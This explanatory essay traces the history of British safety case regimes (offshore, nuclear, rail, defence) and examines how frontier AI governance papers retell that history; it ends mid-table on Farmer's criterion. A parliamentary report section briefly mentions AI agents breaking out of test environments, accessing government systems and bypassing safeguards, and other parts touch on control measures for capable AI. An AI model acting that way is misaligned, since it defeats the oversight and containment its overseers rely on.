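# How frontier AI governance writing retells the history of safety cases

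## What a safety case is and which laws have required one

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a hazardous system is safe enough to use. In Britain, operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms must produce one, and operators of chemical plants have a similar duty. Researchers and policy writers have recently proposed requiring safety cases from companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

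These proposals rely on the record of the older industries. In 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men on a North Sea oil platform. In a popular version of that record, the disaster and the public inquiry that followed led Britain to replace detailed safety rules with broad goals, and the change worked. Testing this version requires defining its main terms carefully, because their meanings have varied between industries and over time.

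### The definition

AI papers borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its Defence Standard 00-56, which covers buying military equipment, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The Ministry repeats the definition in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its online guidance for staff who run equipment projects.

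Under this definition, test results are not a safety case until someone explains why they show that the system is safe. The claim of safety covers only one use in one setting, and the guidance lists a new role or a new operating environment among the reasons to revise the case. A safety case may need only a few pages for low-risk equipment, but it can run to thousands of documents for an old nuclear plant.

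The legal definitions of a safety case do not use the word "argument". The *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define it as a document containing listed particulars, some of which must demonstrate that the operator has identified the major hazards and taken suitable measures against them. The standard nuclear site licence, reprinted in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Licence condition handbook* (2017), defines it simply as the document or documents the licensee produces under Condition 14. ONR does ask for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but in its guidance for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022).

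The phrase "safety case" can mean a document, the legal regime that compels an operator to write it, or a diagram that sets out its argument in a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The legal regime is more clearly called a safety case regime. It comprises the law, regulator, inspection and penalties under which an operator must produce a safety case and keep to it. Onshore chemical law requires nearly the same document but calls it a "safety report". Under the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the operator of a site in the higher of two hazard tiers must prepare one to show that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them.

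### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

The body that controls the risk usually writes the safety case or has a contractor write it. British offshore law calls this body the duty holder, which on an oil or gas production platform is the operator. An independent verifier examines the equipment on which safety depends. The platform may not operate until a "competent authority" accepts the safety case. This authority consists of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the Secretary of State, acting jointly.

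In defence, by contrast, a contractor often writes the safety case on behalf of a Ministry project team. The project's safety committee reviews a shorter safety case report that summarises it, together with an independent safety auditor if the project has one. An official with delegated responsibility then authorises the report and thereby accepts the risk. No one signs off the full body of evidence. Some systems also need approval from a defence regulator.

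A defence safety case may validly conclude that the equipment is not safe enough. The duty holder, usually someone in the military command that will use the equipment, then decides whether to use it anyway. If a risk remains "unacceptable" after every practicable measure has been taken, the matter goes to senior officers under ASEMS, and they may accept the risk in writing, for example because of military necessity.

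The railways began with a third arrangement. Under the *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, a company running a station often needed the company that controlled the track and other infrastructure to accept its safety case. Johnson's *Safety Cases* explains that train operators also sent their safety cases to that company, and that the state's railway inspectors checked that it considered them properly. The statement that "the regulator approves the safety case" is therefore true of offshore oil, only partly true of defence, and was untrue of much of the early railway regime.

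### Prescriptive and goal-based regulation

Prescriptive regulation specifies the precautions an operator must take, while goal-based regulation specifies the result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. Peter Wilkinson, then an official in the Australian government's Offshore Safety Section, gives an example of each from British factory law in his seminar paper *Safety Cases* (2002).

Wilkinson's example of a prescriptive law is the Power Press Regulations 1965. After a worker set the tools on a power press, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested all its safety devices. The rule specifies who must do what, to which machine and when. Many people credited the regulations and active factory inspectors with a dramatic fall in accidents. Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to separate the causes, but believes the rules would have achieved less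 without the inspectors.

His goal-based example comes from the Factories Act 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory owner has to work out which parts are dangerous and what sort of fence will do. The 1961 wording restated legislation from the early 1900s, so British law was setting safety goals decades before anyone required a safety case. His prescriptive example, the detailed power press rules, is newer, which is hard to reconcile with any history in which prescriptive rules came first and goals replaced them.

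In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), a review of six British industries, Sujan, Habli and colleagues nevertheless describe a shift from compliance-based to more goal-based regulation over the previous 20 years. The two accounts are compatible if goal-based regulation already existed and became more common. Sujan and colleagues contrast the newer approach with "predominantly prescriptive" regimes, in which a company claims safety by meeting the regulator's technical requirements, but this contrast doesn't imply that goal-setting was new.

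Safety goals need a test of how much risk reduction is enough. The usual British test is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which weighs the cost of reducing a risk further against the benefit. Its legal basis is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

A safety case regime still involves prescriptive rules, but in Wilkinson's account the operator writes them. It describes in the safety case how it will isolate plant, test for leaks and control dangerous work. Once the regulator accepts that description, departing from it is an offence. Wilkinson also rejects the idea that this is self-regulation, since the system depends on a regulator with enough staff to check what happens on site.

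### Five common features

Wilkinson finds five features in all the UK's safety case regimes:

- The operator of the installation writes the safety case, since nobody else knows the plant in enough depth.
- The safety case identifies the safety-critical aspects of the installation, in its management as well as its machinery.
- Those aspects have performance standards, statements in words or numbers of what a piece of equipment, a person or a procedure must achieve.
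- The workforce takes part.
- A competent and independent regulator scrutinises the case and can prohibit the activity if it finds serious shortcomings.

Offshore law matches this list closely. The first such rules, the *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, required a statement of performance standards. Under the 2015 regulations, the operator must summarise how workers took part in preparing the safety case, and the safety-critical elements can include computer programs. The original railway regime fits the fifth feature badly, because another company with commercial ties to the applicant often accepted the safety case. Wilkinson favours safety cases and drew up his list while explaining what makes them succeed, so it is best read as a description of a well-built regime, which a particular law may fall short of.

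### The regimes and their dates

The nuclear regime shows why safety case regimes are hard to date. The opening part of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 made it an offence to install or run a reactor without a site licence, though it exempted the state's Atomic Energy Authority. It also required the minister to attach whatever conditions seemed necessary or desirable for safety. The phrase "safety case" does not appear in that part or in the sections on licences.

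The duty comes from the licence conditions instead. Condition 14 requires the licensee to make arrangements for producing safety cases, and Condition 23 requires it to have an adequate one for any operation that may affect safety. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), there are typically 36 standard conditions, most of them goal-setting, and licensing dates from the early 1960s. The 1965 date therefore refers to a power to impose conditions, and is not evidence that operators were writing documents called safety cases from the start.

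In defence, the requirement came through procurement. Sujan and colleagues trace it to 1996, when Issue 2 of Defence Standard 00-56 made safety cases an essential part of buying defence systems. Issue 3 followed in January 2005. As Hamilton describes in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, it stopped prescribing specific processes and called for explicit arguments from suppliers, supported by compelling evidence. The definition that AI writers borrow therefore comes from a purchasing standard whose wording includes no outside licensing authority.

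The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 replaced the safety case on the railways. They require a company running trains on the main line to have a safety management system and a safety certificate instead. The newest safety case regime is in the Building Safety Act 2022, which requires those responsible for an occupied residential tower in England to prepare a safety case report.

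| Field | First rule | Date | Later rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Site licence conditions under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | Act wholly in force 1 December 1965 | 36 standard conditions, including 14 and 23 on safety cases |
| Onshore chemicals | Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (safety report) | 1984 | New regulations in 1999; present version in force 1 June 2015 |
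| Offshore oil and gas | *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* | In force 31 May 1993 | New versions in force 6 April 2006 and 19 July 2015 |
| Rail | *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* | In force 28 February 1994 | Safety certificate for main-line trains after 30 September 2006 |
| Defence | Defence Standard 00-56, Issue 2 | 1996 | Issue 3, January 2005 |
| High-rise homes | Building Safety Act 2022 | 2022 | None |

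Nuclear licensing and the chemical safety report both predate Piper Alpha.

### A gas leak, from hazard to decision

Suppose an operator plans a platform with a gas compressor, and a joint in the compressor's pipework could leak. The gas could catch fire and kill people on board, so the leak is a potential major accident. This category covers fires, explosions, releases and structural failures, but not everyday workplace injuries. The 2015 regulations require the operator to identify the hazard and assess its likelihood and consequences.

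This first step can reveal unexpected problems. Wilkinson reports that on one platform from the 1970s, the people preparing the safety case found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and the operator spent about £6 million on changes.

The operator then chooses controls. To make a leak less likely, it sets a procedure for assembling joints, tests the joints for leaks and requires a written permit before anyone opens the pipework. To limit the harm from a leak that still happens, it installs gas detectors, shutdown valves and a blast wall in front of the living quarters. The valves are safety-critical elements because their purpose is to limit a major accident, and each needs a performance standard, such as closing within 30 seconds of an alarm.

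The operator then needs evidence that the controls will work. It can time the valves in tests, calculate how much gas would escape before they close, and set out a maintenance schedule. The independent verifier examines the valves and reports on them. A numerical estimate of the risk may also help, but Wilkinson warns that the failure data often come from ordinary valves and may not apply to the very large, individually made ones on platforms.

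He gives a case in which such an estimate was misleading. On a gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor beside the accommodation block. According to the calculation, the risk did not justify any modifications, but engineering judgement favoured making some. Moving the pipeline or building separate accommodation was not reasonably practicable. Stronger blast walls, stronger pipeline supports and an automatic system for venting the gas were reasonably practicable, and all three were installed.

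The operator must submit the safety case at least six months before production starts, unless the authority allows less time. The authority can ask for more information or for changes. If it notifies the operator that it considers the proposed measures insufficient, the platform must not operate. The operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the prohibition stays in force during the appeal.

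Once a safety case is accepted, the operator has a legal duty to do what it describes. If the crew skips the leak test described in the safety case, the operator commits an offence unless it can prove one of two narrow defences. One is that following the procedure would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

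## How papers on frontier AI tell the history

Several leading proposals for AI safety cases include almost none of the standard account, the popular story of Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's public inquiry. They introduce the safety case as something other industries already use, without explaining where it came from. One paper gives a short history, in a single paragraph that names no accident. Evidence against the standard account counts against an AI paper only where the paper relies on that account, so the exact wording of these passages matters.

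### The fullest version

The historical paragraph is in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper argues that AI companies should write safety cases to inform their own decisions, and that governments should consider using them in regulation.

Papers on frontier AI begin the history with energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies traditionally showed that a product was safe by following specific design rules. After "accidents in the 1960s-80s", people questioned this approach because it did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as the alternative and then spread to other fields, including defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars.

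The paper's main text does not mention Piper Alpha or Cullen, and its historical paragraph names no law or regulator. By staying vague, Buhl and colleagues avoid the most obvious mistake in the standard account. Nuclear licensing and chemical safety reports both came before Piper Alpha, and the paper's three-decade range covers all three.

The paragraph has its own problems, however. It lists transport among the sectors where safety cases emerged, but British railway companies did not have to produce them until 1994, later than offshore operators. It also begins the history with design rules, although British factory law was already setting broad safety goals in the early 1900s. It gives one explanation for several industries, although each had its own accidents, regulator and legislation.

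Buhl and colleagues write that a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing nuclear plants, onshore or offshore petrochemical installations, and rail operators. This is close to the law for offshore platforms. They cite British rules from 2000 and a European guide to risk assessment from 2009 for railways. But Britain had dropped the railway safety case in 2006, so the claim was 18 years out of date for British railways when the paper appeared.

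### Passing mentions

An earlier and widely cited paper, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), has even less history in its introduction. It describes the safety case as a method that six British industries use to present safety evidence. The paper is mainly about the arguments an AI developer could make. A developer might argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system can be trusted to behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

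Clymer and colleagues borrow tools from the older industries. They model their framework on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to list the ways each part of a system could fail. They take a grid from civil aviation that combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity, so that regulators tolerate only very low probabilities of the worst outcomes. They also compare reassessing AI systems to renewing certificates in the nuclear industry. None of this depends on how safety cases began or whether a particular law reduced accidents.

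Geoffrey Irving's 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI* sets out the plans of the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government research body since renamed the AI Security Institute. The post quotes the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and refers to "existing industries which use safety cases", but doesn't say where safety cases originated or mention any accident. A later post for the institute by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, calls safety cases "a widely used technique" and cites four earlier works. Neither post contains the words "Piper Alpha" or "Cullen".

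*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, includes a passage on future research that cites the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 as the law that requires safety cases "within energy". The regulations date from four years after the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea, which the passage does not mention. The passage also describes them as current law, although Britain has replaced them twice, and they covered offshore oil and gas rather than energy in general. It is still right that safety cases in older industries rest on laws and technical standards, and that frontier AI lacks the relevant standards.

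AI companies also make the comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case of the kind "used in other safety-critical industries". OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It assumes that safety cases in those two industries are rigorous.

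### A parliamentary report that argues from recent incidents

The most recent British proposal comes from *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The fifth is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release", which the report covers in a part headed "Pre-release safety evidence".

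Several of the other gaps correspond to parts of the offshore safety case regime. The committee finds that AI lacks independent verification of developers' safety claims, and that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's release. Offshore law provides for both. The list has no direct equivalent of the offshore regime's worker participation, and the nearest item is better protection for whistleblowers.

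In its summary, the committee supports these conclusions with recent incidents rather than the history of other industries. In those incidents, AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee also notes that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. One of its proposals, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, resembles goal-based regulation. However, requiring evidence before release is looser than requiring a safety case, because a developer could meet the requirement with extensive test results and no argument.

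Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the Prime Minister took up many of the report's principles on 30 November. In the exchange Byrne published, the Prime Minister quoted a warning from AISI that companies are now using AI to build their next models. If Britain adopts something like a safety case regime for AI, the immediate reasons may have little to do with the history of safety cases in the North Sea.

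### The passages compared

The table covers the passages described above. The last column records criticism of safety cases in the older industries, but not warnings that AI is a harder problem.

| Passage | Origin given | Accident named | Reason for the change | Claim of success | Criticism admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, introduction | None | None | None | None, only use in six British industries | None |
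| Buhl and colleagues | Energy, petrochemicals and transport | None, only "accidents in the 1960s-80s" | Design rules did not encourage comprehensive assessment | Practitioners mostly think safety cases effective | Little empirical evidence; false assurance; weak review |
| AISI, 2024 post | None | None | None | None | None |
| Buhl, Hilton and colleagues | None | None | None | None, only wide use | None |
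| *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, future research | None, but cites the 1992 offshore regulations | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, opening | None | None | None | Implies rigour in aviation and nuclear power | None |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, summary | None | None from older industries | None | None | None |

None of these passages contains the full standard account. Buhl and colleagues tell its general story about accidents and rules, but no passage mentions the particular disaster and inquiry that are also part of it.

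### Where the history comes from

Buhl and colleagues rely on two safety specialists for their historical paragraph. They cite Nancy Leveson's *The use of safety cases in certification and regulation* (2011) for the sectors where safety cases emerged and the earlier reliance on design rules, and a 2017 handbook chapter by Tim Kelly for the accidents and the doubts about rules.

Buhl and colleagues cite Leveson in support of a favourable history of safety cases, but later in the same paragraph they list the same work among the criticisms of safety cases. They cite it again for the warning that errors and confirmation bias can undermine a safety case unless a capable body reviews it. A reader who sees only the historical sentence would not know that it relies on a critic's work.

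Buhl and colleagues base their method on Kelly's chapter, using it to define the objectives, arguments and evidence that make up a safety case. The chapter is also their source for why the older approach fell out of favour. That explanation may be right, but their reliance on one source for both is a reason to check it against the inquiries and laws of the time, which the historical paragraph doesn't cite.

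Buhl and colleagues cite only one accident inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. They use it to support their point about capable reviewers, not in their account of how safety cases originated.

Buhl and colleagues cite three other works for their list of industries that use safety cases. One is a 2007 conference paper by J. R. Inge, *The safety case, its development and use in the United Kingdom*. They also cite it for the practical point that a safety case makes it easier to see what follows when evidence changes, and for their comparison of safety cases with specific rules. They do not cite it in their historical paragraph, although its title suggests that it covers the history an AI reader would want. The later AISI post cites it only to show that safety cases are widely used.

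The other two works come from healthcare. The Health Foundation, a British health charity, published one in 2012. Sujan and colleagues published the other in 2016, in a paper on whether healthcare providers should write safety cases. Both works survey other industries to decide whether to borrow the practice, much as AI writers do today. An AI paper that cites them for the state of those industries is therefore supporting its proposal with a summary written for another field that was also considering safety cases.

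The review by Sujan and colleagues gives dates for the shift towards goal-based regulation and for the defence requirement. The introduction by Clymer and colleagues cites that review for the statement that six industries use safety cases, but leaves out the dates and the difference between a company that chooses to use them and one that must do so by law.

Buhl and colleagues also combine the Ministry of Defence's definition with a history of energy, petrochemicals and transport. A reader could easily assume from this that those industries adopted structured arguments, rather than laws and inspectors, after their accidents.

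### What they say about success

Buhl and colleagues write that there is "little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases", citing *Safety cases: An impending crisis?*, a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Habli and two co-authors. They add that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Major accidents are rare, so a regulator may not learn for many years whether a new regime has prevented any.

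They also report the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very difficult to write and to review well. But they also cite findings that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, and the Health Foundation's description of them as recognised best practice in Britain.

These favourable points are weak evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Practitioners can often tell whether writing a safety case exposed a gap in their reasoning, but they are less able to judge how many explosions or crashes would have happened without it. A profession can also regard a technique as "best practice" before anyone has measured its effects.

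Marie Buhl is the lead author of both the 2024 paper and the later AISI post, but the post leaves out the caveat about the shortage of evidence from other industries, perhaps because it is much shorter. It describes safety cases as widely used and lists many unsolved problems in applying them to AI. Someone who read only the post would not learn that the doubts also extend to the older regimes.

### What they say about transfer

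The main argument in Buhl and colleagues for using safety cases to regulate AI does not depend on any past accident. They list six conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules:

- Experts have little confidence about which precise actions would reduce the risk enough.
- Rules are slow and difficult to change once a regulator has made them.
- Developers know much more than regulators about the technology.
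- The activity is high-risk.
- The requirement would cover few developers and systems.
- Those developers can afford the cost.

They conclude that conditions in the frontier AI industry favour safety cases, though they are less certain about some conditions than others. For example, they rate high risk as only "possible" because experts disagree about how dangerous these systems are.

Buhl and colleagues also describe the advantages of rules, which are usually public, shorter and easier to enforce consistently. Safety cases may be confidential and highly technical, and regulators have to use judgement to assess them. Companies might exploit loopholes in rules, or get an inadequate safety case past a reviewer. Buhl and colleagues do not think either approach is better in the abstract.

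One of their suggestions reverses the standard account, in which goals replace rules that prove inadequate. They write that as AI advances, regulators could use safety cases to discover good practices and then turn those practices into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Clymer and colleagues likewise recommend turning safety cases into "hard standards" where appropriate.

The AI texts also describe the difficulty of transferring safety cases to frontier AI. In the 2024 AISI post, Irving expects safety cases to be harder for frontier AI than for existing industries, because the field lacks established theory and practice. Every method for controlling very capable AI depends on unanswered scientific questions, and researchers disagree about how likely severe risks are and which methods work. OpenAI also attributes the difficulty to the complex new behaviour that emerges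 at each new level of capability. Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on AI safety cases until the methods are more robust, but they want companies to start writing them now because practice will help improve the methods.

### Five claims in the standard account

The standard account contains five claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, Piper Alpha could have changed offshore law without being the origin of safety cases, and the new law could have worked on oil platforms without being suitable for AI.

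1. The claim about origin is that safety cases began with Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry. None of the AI passages makes this claim, and Buhl and colleagues place the beginnings in several industries. Nuclear licence conditions and the chemical safety reports of 1984 are the main evidence to check.
2. The claim about cause is that the disaster exposed the failure of prescriptive rules and so brought about the reform. Buhl and colleagues make a general version of this claim about the accidents of three decades. Testing the specific version means finding out what the Cullen inquiry blamed, and whether reform was already under way before the disaster.
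3. The claim about change is that regulation moved from prescribing precautions to setting goals. Buhl and colleagues describe such a move, and Sujan and colleagues date one to a later period. The test is to compare what the law required of operators before and after.
4. The claim about success is that the new regime made major accidents less frequent or less deadly. None of the AI passages reports a measured reduction. A test would need accident records from before and after the reform, along with some way to separate its effect from changes in technology, the workforce and the amount of activity offshore.
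5. The claim about transfer is that a regime which worked for oil platforms would also work for frontier AI. The AI proposals depend on this claim more than on any of the others, although their authors qualify it heavily. Testing it requires knowing which parts of the older regimes did the work, and whether AI developers and their regulators could reproduce them.

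## Nuclear licensing after the Windscale fire of 1957

British nuclear regulators trace their beginnings to the 1957 fire at Windscale, a plutonium works in north-west England. Parliament passed the first nuclear licensing law less than two years after the fire and 29 years before Piper Alpha. If licensing involved something like a safety case, the claim that safety cases began with Piper Alpha is false. The fire also came shortly before the "accidents in the 1960s-80s" that Buhl and colleagues use to explain the origin of safety cases.

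### The fire

Windscale had two reactors, called piles, that made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. Each was a stack of graphite blocks with uranium fuel inside, and a powerful draught of air carried the heat up a tall chimney. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the designers expected the two piles to produce 100 kg of plutonium a year in total.

Graphite stores energy when neutrons from the fuel knock its atoms out of place. The operators periodically heated the graphite to release this energy, a procedure called a Wigner release. During one of these releases in October 1957, fuel in Pile No. 1 caught fire. The main danger outside the site was radioactive iodine, which settled on pasture and contaminated milk. The authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland.

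Sir William Penney led the first inquiry for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale. His committee interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October, about two weeks after the fire. The government published a less technical version in November but withheld the original for three decades.

The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, then asked Sir Alexander Fleck to chair three further committees. Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Authority had itself drawn attention to "deficiencies in organisation", which Fleck was to help correct. The Authority's reply in Hansard for January 1958 confirms that Fleck's committee on organisation recommended changing and expanding parts of the Authority's Industrial Group. Hansard also shows that by July the Authority was strengthening its safety branch on Fleck's advice.

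The best-known history of the accident is Lorna Arnold's *Windscale 1957* (1992), whose copyright belongs to the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In the foreword, Sir Alan Cottrell compares the accident to a wartime battle, saying both involved misjudgements, professional rivalries and brilliant improvisation.

### Did the fire cause the licensing law?

By the regulator's own account, the Windscale fire led to nuclear licensing. Nuclear Engineering International's report on the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's 40th anniversary conference in 1999 says the fire led to both the first licensing Act and the inspectorate. The website History of Occupational Safety and Health says the inspectorate's origin "lay in the ashes" of the fire. NDA Archives' *1960s*, a page from the nuclear industry's official archive, also gives the fire as the reason for regulation.

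The parliamentary record from the time is less clear. The government was already considering how to control private reactors in February 1956, more than a year and a half before the fire. R. A. Butler told the Commons that a colleague was examining whether industry's growing interest would require new arrangements (Hansard, 1956). At the time, private companies could get nuclear fuel only from the Authority, which gave the state an indirect means of control.

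After the fire, Macmillan assured MPs that it had "no bearing" on the safety of the nuclear power stations then under construction. He said Windscale was a military installation of an entirely different kind. If he was right, the fire was a poor argument for requiring those power stations to be licensed.

The government announced its licensing plans on 10 February 1958, four months after the fire, in reply to a question about reactors run by "bodies other than the Atomic Energy Authority" (Hansard, 10 February 1958). Two weeks earlier, the MP Arthur Palmer had asked about an independent inspectorate for all nuclear establishments. Reginald Maudling, the minister who answered, said the Authority should first study Fleck's report on health and safety (Hansard, 27 January 1958).

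Ministers said little about the fire when they introduced the Bill. When Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, opened the Lords debate in November 1958, according to Hansard, he mentioned the Windscale accident only to say that compensation claims had come to less than £100,000. Maudling did not mention it when he opened the Commons debate in February 1959. He argued that existing law was inadequate or uncertain for the new reactors (Hansard, 1959).

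The opposition raised Windscale. Lord Wilmot pointed out that instruments had detected increased radioactivity as far away as London, and called the Bill's £5 million limit on liability "completely unrealistic". Another peer asked whether the Bill's purpose was merely to let private users escape the cost of accidents (Hansard, 2 December 1958).

Ministers' silence is weak evidence that the fire didn't matter, because they had reasons to play it down. They wanted the public to trust the new power stations, and one MP stressed the stations' export value immediately after Macmillan's statement. Their position on the law also changed. In 1956 Butler was satisfied that under existing powers "we can do what we like", but by 1959 Maudling considered those powers inadequate to give a regular and definite assurance of safety.

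The fire happened between those two statements, but the civil industry was also growing. By late 1958 several power stations were under construction for the electricity boards, and a private company had just started a research reactor at Aldermaston. The fire most likely hastened a law that civil nuclear power would soon have needed anyway.

### The 1959 Act and its inspectors

The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act received royal assent on 9 July 1959, according to Hansard's index of debates. Ministers explained that the Bill would require anyone other than the Atomic Energy Authority or a government department to have a site licence to build or run a reactor on land. The minister would be able to attach safety conditions covering design, siting, operation and maintenance, among other things, and vary them case by case.

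Before this, the Authority had informally done some of a regulator's work. The electricity boards' reactors were designed in close consultation with its Health and Safety Branch, according to Hansard for April 1958. Under the Act, the minister would appoint inspectors to give him expert advice. He also planned a separate committee of leading nuclear safety experts, because the science was changing quickly. Fleck, who had investigated the Authority after the fire, became the committee's chairman, according to Hansard (1960). In that role he advised ministers on licensing operators other than the Authority.

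Ministers described the conditions they could impose, but did not say that an operator must submit a structured case for safety. Sir Frank Soskice, speaking for the opposition, expected a code to develop and the conditions to become comprehensive over time. He doubted that anyone yet knew enough to foresee every risk, but did not think this was a reason to delay.

The Act's other main purpose was compensation. A licensee had to pay for injury or damage from radioactivity even if it had not been negligent, up to £5 million for each occurrence. It had to hold insurance or other funds to cover that amount, and Parliament would decide how to meet any larger claims.

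### The exemption for the Authority

The Atomic Energy Authority, whose reactor had burned, did not need a licence. Mills defended the exemption by arguing that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would have to follow it much more closely than a commercial power station. The inspectorate would therefore have to be much larger and as expert in advanced research as the Authority's own scientists. He added that the Authority already had an absolute legal duty to prevent radioactive injury or damage, and was carrying out Fleck's safety recommendations.

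Maudling summed up the problem as "quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("who will guard the guards themselves?"). He thought it "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about reactors. Macmillan had given a similar answer in 1957, when an MP asked for an independent committee to investigate future accidents. He said that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another.

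The government planned weaker control over the Authority. The Authority would not have a licence, so the inspectors would have no licensing powers over it. Instead, the Prime Minister would direct it to follow the licensing department's codes of practice "so far as practicable" and to keep the department informed about safety.

The exemption ended in stages. Fuel production and reprocessing came under the Act in 1970, according to Nuclear Engineering International, as the government moved this work from the Authority to a new company, British Nuclear Fuels. The Authority stayed exempt until the 1990s. By August 1993, section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* no longer contained the words exempting it. The atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield lost their own exemption in 1997.

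### Does the safety case date from 1959 or 1965?

Feakins and colleagues, writing in 2026 about AI safety cases, date the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, citing Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review. The second licensing Act dates from that year, but it was a less important turning point for safety than their choice of date implies.

The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* describes itself as consolidating two earlier Acts, the 1959 Act and an amending Act from earlier in 1965. The amending Act mainly carried out international agreements on liability, according to the debate in Hansard (1964). The consolidating Act treated anything done under the earlier Acts as done under the new one, so existing licences stayed valid.

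Under the Act, inspectors could enter a site, carry out tests and demand documents. A licensee that broke a safety condition committed an offence, as did any worker responsible for the breach. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

The phrase "safety case" does not appear in the 1965 Act as Parliament passed it. It is very unlikely to have appeared in the 1959 Act either, because the 1965 Act was a consolidation Act, which restates existing law.

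Some writers attribute the modern duty to the 1965 Act itself. Brookes-Mann (2017), in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, says that the Act "stipulates" licence conditions, including Condition 14 on safety documentation, but the Act lets the minister choose the conditions. Wilkinson more accurately places the duty in a standard licence condition. He also says that the Act requires a licence from the Health and Safety Executive, which was true when he wrote in 2002, but under the 1965 text the minister granted licences.

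The present set of 36 licence conditions can't date from 1965. The inspectorate introduced Condition 36, on managing changes to a licensee's organisation, as part of its response to downsizing and the growing use of contractors (Nuclear Engineering International, 1999).

Even now, not all the licence conditions use the phrase "safety case". Conditions 14 and 23 do, but according to ONR's guide for inspectors, the conditions on construction, commissioning, modification and decommissioning instead require "adequate documentation to justify safety". Earlier licences may also have required operators to justify safety in writing without using the phrase, so the practice could be older than the term.

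The early 1970s provide firmer evidence of such a document. The inspectorate stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because an inspector was unhappy with the design of their boilers. The redesign and modifications took nearly 18 months and were very expensive for the state electricity company, the Central Electricity Generating Board. The Board worried that inspectors would demand more changes late in construction. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this concern led to the "pre-construction preliminary safety report", which gave inspectors an account of a reactor's safety before building began.

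The Hartlepool report did part of what a modern safety case does, but under another name. It came out of a costly dispute over a design, not directly out of an accident.

The date when British nuclear regulators first used the exact phrase "safety case" is uncertain, and neither Act establishes it. But the licensing powers and the pre-construction reports both came well before Piper Alpha, which contradicts the claim that the idea began offshore.

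### Farmer's criterion

Licensing did not settle how safe a reactor had to be. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the Atomic Energy Authority, proposed answering this numerically, by estimating how often each accident would happen and how much radioactive iodine it would release. Designers had often chosen the worst accident they considered credible and shown that the reactor could withstand it, but Farmer thought there was no sharp boundary between credible and incredible accidents.

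His criterion is a line on a graph that shows the highest permitted frequency for a release of each size. An accident below the line is rare enough for its size, while one above it is too frequent and calls for a change to the reactor. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent multiplication by the same amount. The slope usually given for the line is −1.5, which corresponds to this formula:

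F = k / R^1.5

Here R is the size of the release, F is the highest permitted frequency, and k is a constant that sets how strict the whole line is. If R is ten times larger, F must be 10^1.5 (about 32) times smaller. The table shows the effect, with the smallest release as the baseline.

| Size of release | Permitted frequency | Frequency multiplied by size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/32 | about 1/3 |
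| 100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10 |
| 1,000 | about 1/32,000 | about 1/32 |

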